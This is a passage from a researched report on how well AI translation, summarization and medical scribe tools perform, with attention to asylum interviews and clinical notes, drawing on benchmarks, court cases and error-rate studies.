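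Part of the machines' success may come from how raters judge translations. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that depart from the reference and favour literal machine output. The 2025 competition's annotators saw the source text, and many were professional translators, which should have reduced this bias. Kocmi and colleagues still accept that the annotators' stylistic preferences may have affected the human scores. They also note that the competition's human translations may not have had the checks that sworn translations do.

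The competition's choice of texts and languages is a larger problem for asylum interviews. The texts were mostly news, fiction, social media posts and online videos, and none of the 16 language pairs involved translation into English. Persian, the closest relative of Dari in the competition, appeared only in a track with automatic scoring, which can be misleading. One system came first in the automatic rankings for nearly every language but did considerably worse with human judges, possibly because its developers had trained it on similar scores.

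Systems did worst on speech, where they mainly worked from automatic transcripts. The best system for translating into Estonian scored 97 on fiction and 71 on speech. Kocmi and colleagues think transcription errors are the likely reason. An asylum office that feeds machine transcripts into translation software has the same problem.

### Languages with little training data

Quality varies most among languages with little text for models to learn from. In the 2025 competition, the best system scored 95 out of 100 in Bhojpuri, an Indian language related to Hindi, but only 10 in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. Systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai. The Maasai score is hard to interpret, because the human translation also scored about 10 and the annotators hardly agreed. Kocmi and colleagues still judged the quality "largely unusable".

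The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much data a language has. Pashto, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, has about 45 to 55 million speakers, but *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) cites a rating of only 1 on a 0-to-5 scale of digital resources. For Southern Uzbek, spoken in northern Afghanistan, *Filling the Gap for Uzbek* (2025) calls its work the first dedicated effort to build resources for neural translation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) extends machine translation to 1,600 languages, but treats evaluation as a problem in addition to the shortage of training data. A buyer may therefore see a language on a product's list but find no good evidence of how well the product translates it.

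Court and colleagues describe a visit two of them made in September 2025 to an American emergency call centre that had introduced text messaging in 55 languages. The software accepted only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and only Nepali in its traditional script, although most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. Two colleagues who tried it in their native Arabic and Nepali both had difficulty. The centre had received no test results from its supplier, and people who texted it did not learn that software was translating their words. This short trial did not measure error rates, but it showed a clear mismatch between the listed languages and the way people write them.

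*LaoBench* (2025) found that translation error rates for Lao were highest in legal and administrative texts and in texts that depend on local culture, and an asylum file often contains both.

Even in languages with plenty of data, legal translators remain cautious. Clément-Wilz and colleagues summarize a survey of almost 500 translators at the EU, the UN and other international organizations. Most saw more advantages than disadvantages in machine translation, mainly because it saves time, but they complained of inconsistent terminology and unpredictable mistakes. Clément-Wilz and colleagues conclude that machine translation can't yet fully meet the standard for legal texts, especially binding ones, and suggest deciding how much AI to use by type of document. American health care already takes a similar approach by requiring a human translator to review critical texts. The article grew out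 of a March 2024 conference, so it offers little evidence about the latest models.

### Errors in court and at the roadside

India's Supreme Court uses AI to translate its judgments into 18 Indian languages, according to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026) reports that Justice K. V. Viswanathan found an error in the Hindi version of his first judgment for the court. The judgment began, as many do, with "leave granted", which means that the court has agreed to hear a full appeal. The Hindi version meant that the litigant's time off had been approved.

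That mistake shows how AI can mistranslate a legal term that is also an everyday word. It is funny and easy to spot, and it probably harmed nobody. It is also fairly old. Bar and Bench's *Flip side of AI translation?* shows that a Supreme Court judge was already telling the story in August 2024.

A similar confusion determined whether prosecutors could use the evidence in an American drugs case. On 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, and typed questions into Google Translate. The trooper testified that he asked to search the car. Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah" and "go", and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

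At a later hearing, Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* means to look for something, and Google Translate turned the Spanish back into "Can I find the car". The police camera had recorded the spoken answers, but nobody had a record of what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen. An interpreter counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand.

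In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas excluded the drugs from evidence because the government had not proved that Cruz-Zamora had knowingly consented to the search. The government argued that the trooper had reasonably relied on Google Translate, and that someone who doesn't speak Spanish could not have checked a live interpreter either. That is a fair point, but the court answered that the trooper had more reliable options. It judged the app by its use, and thought officers might reasonably use it to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search.

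Other courts have reached different results. In *Salas Antuna* (2017), a Texas court accepted "puedo buscar", although the officer had also asked in English and the driver had opened the boot. In a later case involving a suspect named Ramirez-Mendoza, the app used *registrar*. According to Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent*, the court was not convinced, partly because the government offered no evidence that *registrar* means "to search". In fact, it is the usual Spanish verb for a police search and a better translation than the one the Texas court accepted.

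The Kansas trooper could have caught the *buscar* error without knowing any Spanish, by translating the question back into English. This check is quick and often useful, but it would not help the caseworker with the police radio, because "he" translates back into Dari as *u*, the same word as in the original.

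## Summarization: choices, errors and how to measure them

Summarization is the least mechanical of the three tasks. Transcribers and translators try to keep everything the applicant said, so the source determines most of their output. A summarizer who cuts a 12,000-word interview to 600 words has to choose which parts to keep, and even a perfect recording doesn't determine that choice. A caseworker can check a doubtful translation by translating it back, but can't check a summary this way because the full interview can't be reconstructed from it.

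### What a summarizer has to decide

Suppose the invented applicant also says that they stayed in Kabul for eight months after their brother disappeared, because their mother was too ill to travel. During that time, police stopped them twice at a checkpoint and asked about the brother. Here are two possible summaries of the account:

> Summary A: Someone took the applicant's brother one night. The applicant did not see who it was, but a neighbour spoke of a police radio. Police later stopped the applicant twice and asked about the brother. The applicant stayed in Kabul for eight months because their mother was too ill to travel.

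> Summary B: The applicant lived in Kabul for eight months after their brother disappeared. They did not see who took him. A neighbour mentioned a police radio.

Every sentence in both summaries is accurate, but readers of A will picture a family that the police may be watching, while readers of B will picture a person who felt safe enough to stay.

Most of the difference comes from selection, since B leaves out the illness and the checkpoint. Order and weight also matter, because B opens with the eight months in Kabul and devotes nearly half its words to them. The rephrasing is harder to notice. "Lived in Kabul" sounds more settled than "stayed in Kabul", and a neighbour who "mentioned" a radio sounds more casual than one who "spoke of" it.

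The right summary depends on what the reader needs. A caseworker assessing the danger to the applicant needs to know about the checkpoint, while a colleague checking the applicant's identity needs names and dates that both summaries omit. If the model is told only to summarize the interview in 600 words, its choices depend on what summaries in its training data usually contain.

How often something is repeated can be a misleading guide to its importance. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews give fake reviews too much weight. The software looks for themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble each other more than real ones do. In an asylum interview, the date of an abduction could look like the main theme only because the caseworker asked about it five times.

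### What a neutral summary could be

The European Commission would exempt "neutral summaries". If a summary only has to avoid recommendations and comments on credibility to count as neutral, A and B both qualify. They could easily lead to different decisions, so stricter definitions are worth trying.

One standard is that a neutral summary adds nothing to the source. This rules out an invented police uniform. Strictly applied, it also rules out dropping "the neighbour said", because the interview shows only that the neighbour made the claim. But summary B and even a blank page would meet this standard, because neither adds anything.

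Another possible definition is equal coverage of both sides, which works best when there are two sides. *NeuS* (2022), an early attempt to generate neutral news summaries, worked from several outlets' reports of the same event. It distinguished biased selection of information from biased wording, and found that biased selection mostly consisted of extra details around the main facts. A summarizer given several reports can at least detect which details only one outlet included.

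An asylum interview contains only one person's account, so the "sides" would have to be the statements that support the claim and those that weaken it. Software that sorts statements this way is already assessing the case and would lose the exemption. Giving each side equal space can also distort the account. If 18 passages support the claim and two weaken it, splitting the summary evenly between the two groups gives each weakening passage nine times as much space as each supporting one.

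Proportional coverage avoids that distortion but treats longer passages as more important. The applicant's statement about the abduction and the radio is 18 words long, so a summary one-twentieth the length of the original would give it less than one word.

The most useful definition of a neutral summary is one that doesn't change what a reader would decide. This is close to the AI Act's idea of material influence, and an office can test it by giving some caseworkers the transcript and others the summary. The test needs a large sample, though. If caseworkers grant 50% of claims when they read transcripts and 45% when they read summaries, the office needs about 1,560 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need fewer if both groups judged the same cases.

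Even under this definition, a summary that said only "weak claim, refuse" would pass whenever readers of the transcript would have refused the claim anyway. Errors that help some applicants and hurt others can also cancel out in the overall grant rate, so the office has to compare decisions case by case. A sensible standard would combine two of the definitions by requiring that a summary contain nothing the interview doesn't support and not measurably change decisions.

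### Four kinds of error

| Error | Invented example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "The man wore a police uniform." | Check each sentence of the summary against the source |
| Omission | No mention of the mother's illness | List the facts a reader needs and count how many the summary contains |
| Overgeneralization | "Police regularly stop the applicant." | Compare how broad each claim is in the summary and in the source |
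| Shift of emphasis | The months in Kabul come first | Compare tone and coverage, or test readers |

The categories overlap. Dropping "the neighbour said" is an omission, but it also leaves a claim that the interview doesn't support.

Most automatic checks of factual consistency start from the summary. They take each sentence and look for support in the source. A check for omissions has to start from the source, so the two checks produce different scores:

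$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{summary sentences that the source supports}}{\text{all sentences in the summary}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{needed facts that the summary contains}}{\text{all needed facts in the source}}$$

All three sentences in Summary B are supported, so it scores 100% for support. Suppose a caseworker needs six facts: the abduction, that the applicant didn't see who did it, the neighbour's remark, the eight months, the illness and the police stops. B contains four of them, so its coverage is 67%, while A contains all six and scores 100%. A developer who optimizes only for support has a reason to make the software leave things out, because deleting a doubtful sentence can raise the support score even if the sentence is important.

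Coverage is harder to measure because somebody has to read the whole source and list the facts a reader needs. Two experienced caseworkers might well write different lists. Having a language model write the list saves this work, but the score then depends on the model's selection of important facts, which is one of the things the test is supposed to check.

### From the Australian trial to current products

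The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial markets regulator, ran one of the first official comparisons of AI and human summaries. The trial ran from 15 January to 16 February 2024 with help from Amazon's cloud business, interest.co.nz reports. It used Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023.

Ten ASIC staff and the model summarized the same public submissions. Reviewers scored the summaries without knowing that AI had written any of them. The human summaries scored 81% and the model's 47%, according to press coverage quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. The human summaries scored higher on every criterion and for every submission.

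The overall score combined several different skills. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that the model got 10 points out of 15 for coherence, close to the humans' 12, but only 5 for identifying recommendations about conflicts of interest. One of the largest gaps was in finding references to ASIC in long documents, which is as much a search task as a summarizing one. A reviewer complained of "strange choices about what to highlight". Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports that the agency expected later models to do better. The trial is now a poor guide to current models' abilities.

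In a much larger test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as crediting an outlet with a claim it never made, were the most common, affecting 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's. The BBC had run a similar test earlier that year. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the BBC's two rounds.

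The broadcasters mainly tested how well assistants answer questions about the news, which is harder than summarizing a given text, although people often cite these figures as error rates for AI summaries. To answer such a question, an assistant has to find sources, choose between them and combine them. A tool that summarizes one interview already has its source, so most of the sourcing problems can't arise.

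*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries directly and found better results. The researchers had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet summarize 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets in February and March 2026, using each browser's ordinary summary button instead of writing their own instructions. They then had GPT-5.5 compare every sentence of the 41,331 summaries with the original article. Its labels agreed with human ones for 94% of a sample of 880 sentences.

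On average, the articles fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor contradicted. Edge did best, with 88.3% supported, and Chrome worst, with 76.6%. Xia and colleagues examined 90 summaries more closely and found that most problems were loose wording or added background, which was usually true. They estimate that less than 1% of all sentences contain made-up claims.

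Accurate background added to a summary often helps a newspaper reader, but in an asylum file it would be a problem, because a caseworker could mistake a true statement about Kabul's police for part of the applicant's testimony.

These results look much better than the broadcasters', partly because of what each team counted. The broadcasters judged whole answers and Xia and colleagues judged sentences. If each sentence of a ten-sentence summary independently had an 82.8% chance of full support, the chance that all ten had it would be

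$$0.828^{10} \approx 0.15$$

so about 85% of such summaries would contain at least one sentence without full support. Errors probably cluster in some summaries, which would make the real share lower, and most of them are minor.

The browser study's accuracy score measures only whether the source supports the claims in a summary. A browser could summarize a report on a trial without mentioning the acquittal and still score 100%. The study is good evidence that current summarizers rarely add unsupported claims when given the source, but it does not show how often they omit something important.

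### Claims that become too broad

A summary can also turn a limited finding into a general one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from, mostly abstracts from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it had any of three features:

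- It described a whole category without a number or limit, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It used the present tense for a result, which extends it beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

They then checked whether a summary contained a broad conclusion where the original did not. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts contained one when the researchers simply asked for a summary, and when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

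| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy led to worse summaries from every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant tends to make them think of one. More specific instructions might work better. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers tell models to report results in the past tense, and in the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, very specific rules greatly improved translations.

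Some of the broader claims could matter to patients. A Llama 3.3 summary described the diabetes drug dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion was that two particular weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. The method also counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which probably misleads few doctors. The researchers did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claims.

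Human experts did better on this measure. For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries with ones that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI. The difference in how often such conclusions appeared is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 30% of the human summaries had one (an invented figure), about 68% of the AI summaries would. The specialists were also unusually careful writers, and a university press office might do worse than they did.

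The models in this study date from early 2025 or before. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), asked newer models, ordinary people and scientists to rate scientific conclusions. The models rated broad, unqualified claims higher than either group of people did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such claims for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. This suggests that the tendency persists in newer models, although a preference in a survey is weaker evidence than a count of faulty summaries.

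Tense matters more in an asylum interview than in most science. If a summary changes "Police stopped me twice" to "police stop the applicant", it turns two events into a continuing danger. That might help the applicant at first, but at the next interview the caseworker may ask about the other stops, and the applicant will have none to describe.

### Different summaries for men and women

Omissions are hard to count, but a tester can check whether software omits more for one group than another. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a copy of each with only the person's gender changed. Four models summarized both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

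Since the two versions described identical needs, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model. Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma used about 5% more words on physical health for men and about 8% more on mental health. In one summary, a man had gone into hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The matching summary for a woman included only "subsequent health complications". Gemma also described men as having a "complex medical history" more often, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" referred to men.

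Rickman then checked whether Gemma was adding nonexistent illnesses to men's summaries or omitting real ones from women's. He searched every summary from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, out of about 1.6 million opportunities, in which a term appeared in the summary but not in the record. The gap therefore came mainly from omissions and vaguer wording. A check of factual consistency would have missed nearly all of it, because a vague phrase such as "subsequent health complications" is still true.

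A social worker who reads the vaguer summary may think the woman needs less help. Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care, and the differences were small on average, though some pairs were striking. Both newer models were small ones from 2024. The test works on any model, and an asylum office could use it by changing an applicant's gender or ethnic group in a sample of interviews. But it detects only unequal treatment, so it would not show that the software had left the chest infection out of both the man's and the woman's summaries.

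### Shifts of tone and emphasis

Researchers usually measure shifts in tone by classifying the tone of the source and the summary separately and counting how often the labels differ. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues did this in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025) for 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews, labelling each text positive, neutral or negative. To measure emphasis, they divided each source into thirds and compared each third with the summary, using numerical representations of meaning. They recorded a bias towards the beginning if the summary was clearly more similar to the first third than to the middle third.

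UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that the tone changed in 26.5% of cases in the published version of the study. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) puts the bias towards the beginning of the text at 10.12%. Most of the models were small or old, so current products may do better. In the earlier version, Alessa and colleagues found that most shifts in tone were to or from neutral, and that only about 2% to 4% of the review summaries turned praise into criticism or the reverse.

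A bias towards the beginning could be especially harmful in summaries of asylum interviews. If the caseworker starts with questions about identity and travel, the applicant's reasons for fleeing come later and may get too little space in the summary.

The 2026 browser study found that summaries usually made political news calmer. Among articles that expressed anger, 56.1% got a less angry summary. Xia and colleagues also found clearer writing and much less clickbait, which many readers would welcome. But the softening was uneven, with summaries neutralizing 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans and only 22.6% of articles hostile to them. The researchers think this may be because articles can praise a party through tone but criticize it through facts, which remain when the tone changes.

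A calmer summary isn't necessarily neutral. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a benchmark with expert labels, found elevated levels of framing in AI news summaries, even on science and public health. In an asylum claim, the applicant's fear is part of the evidence. The browsers reduced fear in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in 11.7% of those that did not. The results may differ for interview summaries, but an office that asks for a calm, factual style could lose evidence of how frightened an applicant was.

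### Whether summaries change readers' judgments

The largest effect comes from the experiment that selected most heavily for misleading examples. Alessa and colleagues picked cases in which the AI summary had drastically changed a product review's tone, and recruited 70 people to read either the originals or the summaries. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. UC San Diego describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%. The result shows how much a badly distorted summary can matter, but is little evidence about the effect of ordinary ones.

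Less extreme summaries have smaller effects. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on four debated health topics. Some saw an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, while a control group saw none. The summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take a person from the middle of the group to roughly the 60th percentile. Summaries that stressed harms also changed people's intentions and policy support, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. Because the control group saw no summary, these effects reflect the added information as well as its slant.

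*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to that of a caseworker who has both a summary and the full text. The researchers asked 278 Americans to rate four products for a friend. Each participant saw the seller's description, an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews, and gave a new rating after each step. The researchers had edited Amazon's real summaries so that the positive and negative versions covered the same features and differed only in the verdict on each.

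On average, a summary moved ratings by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, though in about half the cases the rating did not change. The estimates imply a shift of about 0.9 points when people read the summary before the reviews, and 0.4 when they read it afterwards. A negative summary read first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3. Part of that gap may have arisen because the seller's description had already made people fairly positive, so their ratings had less room to rise.

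The experiment also offers some support for a low risk tier. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants moved about twice as far towards the reviews as towards the summary. Reading the source can therefore undo much of a misleading first impression. But the researchers showed every participant the reviews, whereas a busy caseworker has to choose to open a long transcript.

None of these experiments involved officials deciding real cases. Trained caseworkers have a legal duty to examine the evidence and far more reason to be careful than participants rating a product, so the effect on them could be smaller. It could also be larger, because many of them have heavy caseloads and the material being summarized is much longer than four reviews.

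An office could test whether the summaries influence caseworkers by giving some of them only the transcript and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who read the summary first. Asking caseworkers would probably not settle the question. Wang and colleagues found that participants consistently judged the reviews more helpful than the AI summary, even where the summary had changed their ratings more.

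## Health care: AI scribes, clinical summaries and translated instructions

Much of the evidence on these tools in everyday use comes from health care. An AI scribe both transcribes and summarizes, and the doctor then checks and signs its note. Hospitals also use translation software, for example to translate written take-home instructions for patients who read little English.

### From the recording to the signed note

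An AI scribe that relies on audio misses anything nobody says aloud, such as a lump that a doctor feels but doesn't mention. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing, told the medical news outlet Federal Practitioner that such findings are "systematically underrepresented". Scribes that also use a camera still make errors. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, software that used video and audio of simulated interviews about patients' medicines got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, and in one case it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy.

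Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. Drug names are a weak point because they are rare words. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking clinic, describes software that transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol as a remark that the patient was having no fun. Any doctor would notice those errors. A swap between two real drugs is harder to notice, as when the camera-equipped scribe recorded dutasteride/tamsulosin as solifenacin/tamsulosin, both combination pills for urinary problems in men.

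The software also has to work out who said what, and about whom. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports errors that doctors at the University of California, Davis, found in their AI scribe's drafts. One draft listed an anxiety drug as the patient's when it was the spouse's.

A language model then writes the note. Most of the interpretive choices come at this step, because deciding what to leave out "requires judgment", according to *For the record*, a review of the technology. The Dutch-speaking clinic caught a draft that advised continuing chemotherapy, although the patient had only been describing their cancer history and such advice was outside the cardiologist's remit.

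A good transcript doesn't guarantee a good note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated transcripts and notes separately for six products. Two products were rated higher for the note than for the transcript, one was rated lower, and all six left something out.

Finally, the doctor edits the draft and signs it. At UC Davis, doctors left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) unchanged. The average share of words they changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors. Doctors may have read the unchanged drafts and found nothing to fix, since they reported no problems in about two-thirds of the drafts they rated.

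Errors in a signed note can spread because, as Ekstrom (2026) points out in *Beyond Time Saved*, clinicians rely on notes for handovers, billing codes and later treatment. Suppose a draft wrongly states that a patient has diabetes, as one UC Davis draft did, and the doctor signs it without noticing the error. A second doctor copies the medical history into a new note, which electronic records make easy, and a third takes the two notes for independent confirmation. If the hospital has deleted the recording, nobody can trace the error to its origin. Software that summarizes the whole record may also give the diabetes more prominence because it appears repeatedly.

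### How often scribes make errors

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed error count. The researchers recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes sentence by sentence against transcripts, most of them from mock GP consultations. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

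Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a fabrication, and 84 of those were major. The notes also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major. A note had about 29 sentences, so there was roughly one major fabrication for every five notes and two major omissions for every three. In 56 of the fabrications, the note negated a clinically relevant fact, much as the transcript of the asylum interview reversed the applicant's statement.

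These averages combine 18 set-ups, including one in which clinicians wrote the notes. In one set-up, the model had to extract a list of facts before writing, and its 25 notes contained 25 major fabrications. One of the best set-ups produced two major fabrications and no major omissions in 25 notes. The instructions given to a model can therefore greatly affect its accuracy, and a hospital can learn little about a product's accuracy just from knowing which model it uses.

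All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, so they had a commercial interest in showing that careful engineering reduces errors. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date. On the other hand, they started from finished transcripts, so their count excludes speech recognition errors.

Taylor and colleagues studied an AI scribe in actual use. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer doctors used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% and fabrications in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the draft misused something a speaker had actually said. The doctors also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5, such as a wrong dose or advice to take aspirin for ankle pain when that wasn't the plan.

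In Canada, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved scribes for its doctors. Each company received the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes. All 20 approved products made errors:

- Nine fabricated something, such as a referral for therapy or the statement that there were "no masses found".
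- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations.

Accuracy made up 4% of the score that decided approval, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario, and a product could score zero for accuracy and still pass.

The consultant Will Falk told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit covered scribes from 2024 and that every serious user assumes a clinician will review the notes. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, also stressed that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). Falk is right about the age of the products. Twelve out of 20 also isn't an error rate for ordinary consultations, because every product processed the same recordings and a single unclear drug name could explain all twelve errors. The point about review is weaker, because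 Ontario's guidelines told doctors to check the notes but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had.

### Serious errors per 1,000 notes

The UC Davis figures are the best basis for estimating how many serious errors a hospital should expect, because they come from real consultations and include a severity scale. If 19 of 356 drafts contained an error rated 4 or 5, the expected number per 1,000 drafts is

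$$1000 \times \frac{19}{356} \approx 53$$

With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 34 and 82.

These are drafts, and doctors correct many of them. The number of serious errors that survive depends on the share $m$ that doctors miss, which Taylor and colleagues did not measure. One rough approach is to assume that doctors correct every serious error in the drafts they edit and none in the 14.9% they leave unchanged. If both groups of drafts contain serious errors equally often, then $m = 0.149$ and

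$$53 \times 0.149 \approx 8$$

signed notes per 1,000 would contain a serious error. A doctor who writes 15 notes a day would sign one about every eight working days.

The assumptions are crude, and the estimate of 8 could be too high or too low. Doctors probably leave a draft unchanged mostly when it looks right, so those drafts may contain fewer errors than average, which would make the estimate too high. But a doctor can also fix a misspelled name and miss a wrong dose in the same draft, which would make it too low. If doctors miss half of all serious errors, about 27 signed notes per 1,000 would contain one.

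The starting figure of 53 may be too low, because the doctors rated their own drafts, typically about four hours after the visit, and nobody checked the ratings against a recording. Doctors can't easily notice that a note omits something they have forgotten. Asgari and colleagues, whose reviewers had the transcript, reported figures that imply about 190 major fabrications and 640 major omissions per 1,000 notes. Much of the gap comes from their definition of a major error, which includes errors that could change a patient's treatment without threatening serious harm, and some comes from the weaker set-ups in their average. A hospital that compares two products by their published error rates could therefore easily mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in accuracy.

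None of these numbers counts injured patients, since a pharmacist, a nurse or the patient would still have to act on the error.

### Notes that doctors write themselves

Doctors also make errors when they write notes without AI. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. The 450 notes in their own study averaged 0.4 fabrications and 3.8 omissions, which looks slightly better, but the two studies may not have counted the same things. In the set-up where clinicians wrote the notes, they fabricated slightly more than the model and omitted less.

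The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a larger study by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former US soldiers. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written each one. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. According to Federal Practitioner, the largest gap was in a case of back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. The gaps were wider when there was background noise or the speaker wore a mask.

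*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found that an AI scribe's notes in an outpatient clinic averaged 37.1 points out of 40, compared with 34.6 for clinicians' notes from the same appointments. The scribe's notes were more thorough and better organized but slightly less accurate. This comparison covered only 18 pairs of notes.

Both results may be right. In the veterans study, clinicians wrote notes from a recording with no patient waiting, while the outpatient clinicians wrote theirs during a normal working day. AI scribes may well produce worse notes than a doctor who has time to concentrate, but better notes than one who is running late. The outpatient notes are closer to what a hospital would be replacing if it bought a scribe.

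When doctors use an AI scribe, the note in the patient's record is normally an AI draft that the doctor has edited. Taylor Anderson, a physician who led a 2025 study of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there was no research on the quality of these edited notes. Her study found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, but it didn't show how many of them a doctor would have caught. Some evidence is reassuring. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarizes a randomized trial in which documentation time fell without any loss of note quality.

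### Time saved and burnout

That trial found a saving of about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. Other studies found less. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 doctors were randomly assigned to one of two scribes or to none. Doctors given Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no clear change. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably reduced the measured effect.

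Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study that compared more than 1,800 scribe users in five American health systems with 6,770 colleagues. Scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day, a 10% reduction, but with no significant change in work outside normal hours. Ekstrom cites a figure from the health-care company Kaiser Permanente, where scribes reportedly saved more than 7,000 doctors nearly 16,000 hours in ten weeks, or about 14 minutes a week for each doctor.

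The effect on burnout looks larger. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, and some of the improvement may have come from enthusiasm for a new tool. But the randomized trial of Nabla and DAX Copilot also found improvements on measures of stress and exhaustion. These were at least as large with DAX Copilot as with Nabla, even though DAX Copilot saved no measurable time. Doctors may benefit mainly because they can look at the patient instead of the keyboard. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review that pools such studies, rates the evidence as limited, and its estimate for documentation time is compatible with no saving.

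The small time savings matter for safety because checking notes also takes time. If a doctor sees 16 patients a day (an assumed figure), one more minute of checking per note would use up the 16 minutes saved. If a hospital tells doctors to review every note thoroughly, the scribe may make their work more pleasant but not faster.

### How an accurate summary can mislead

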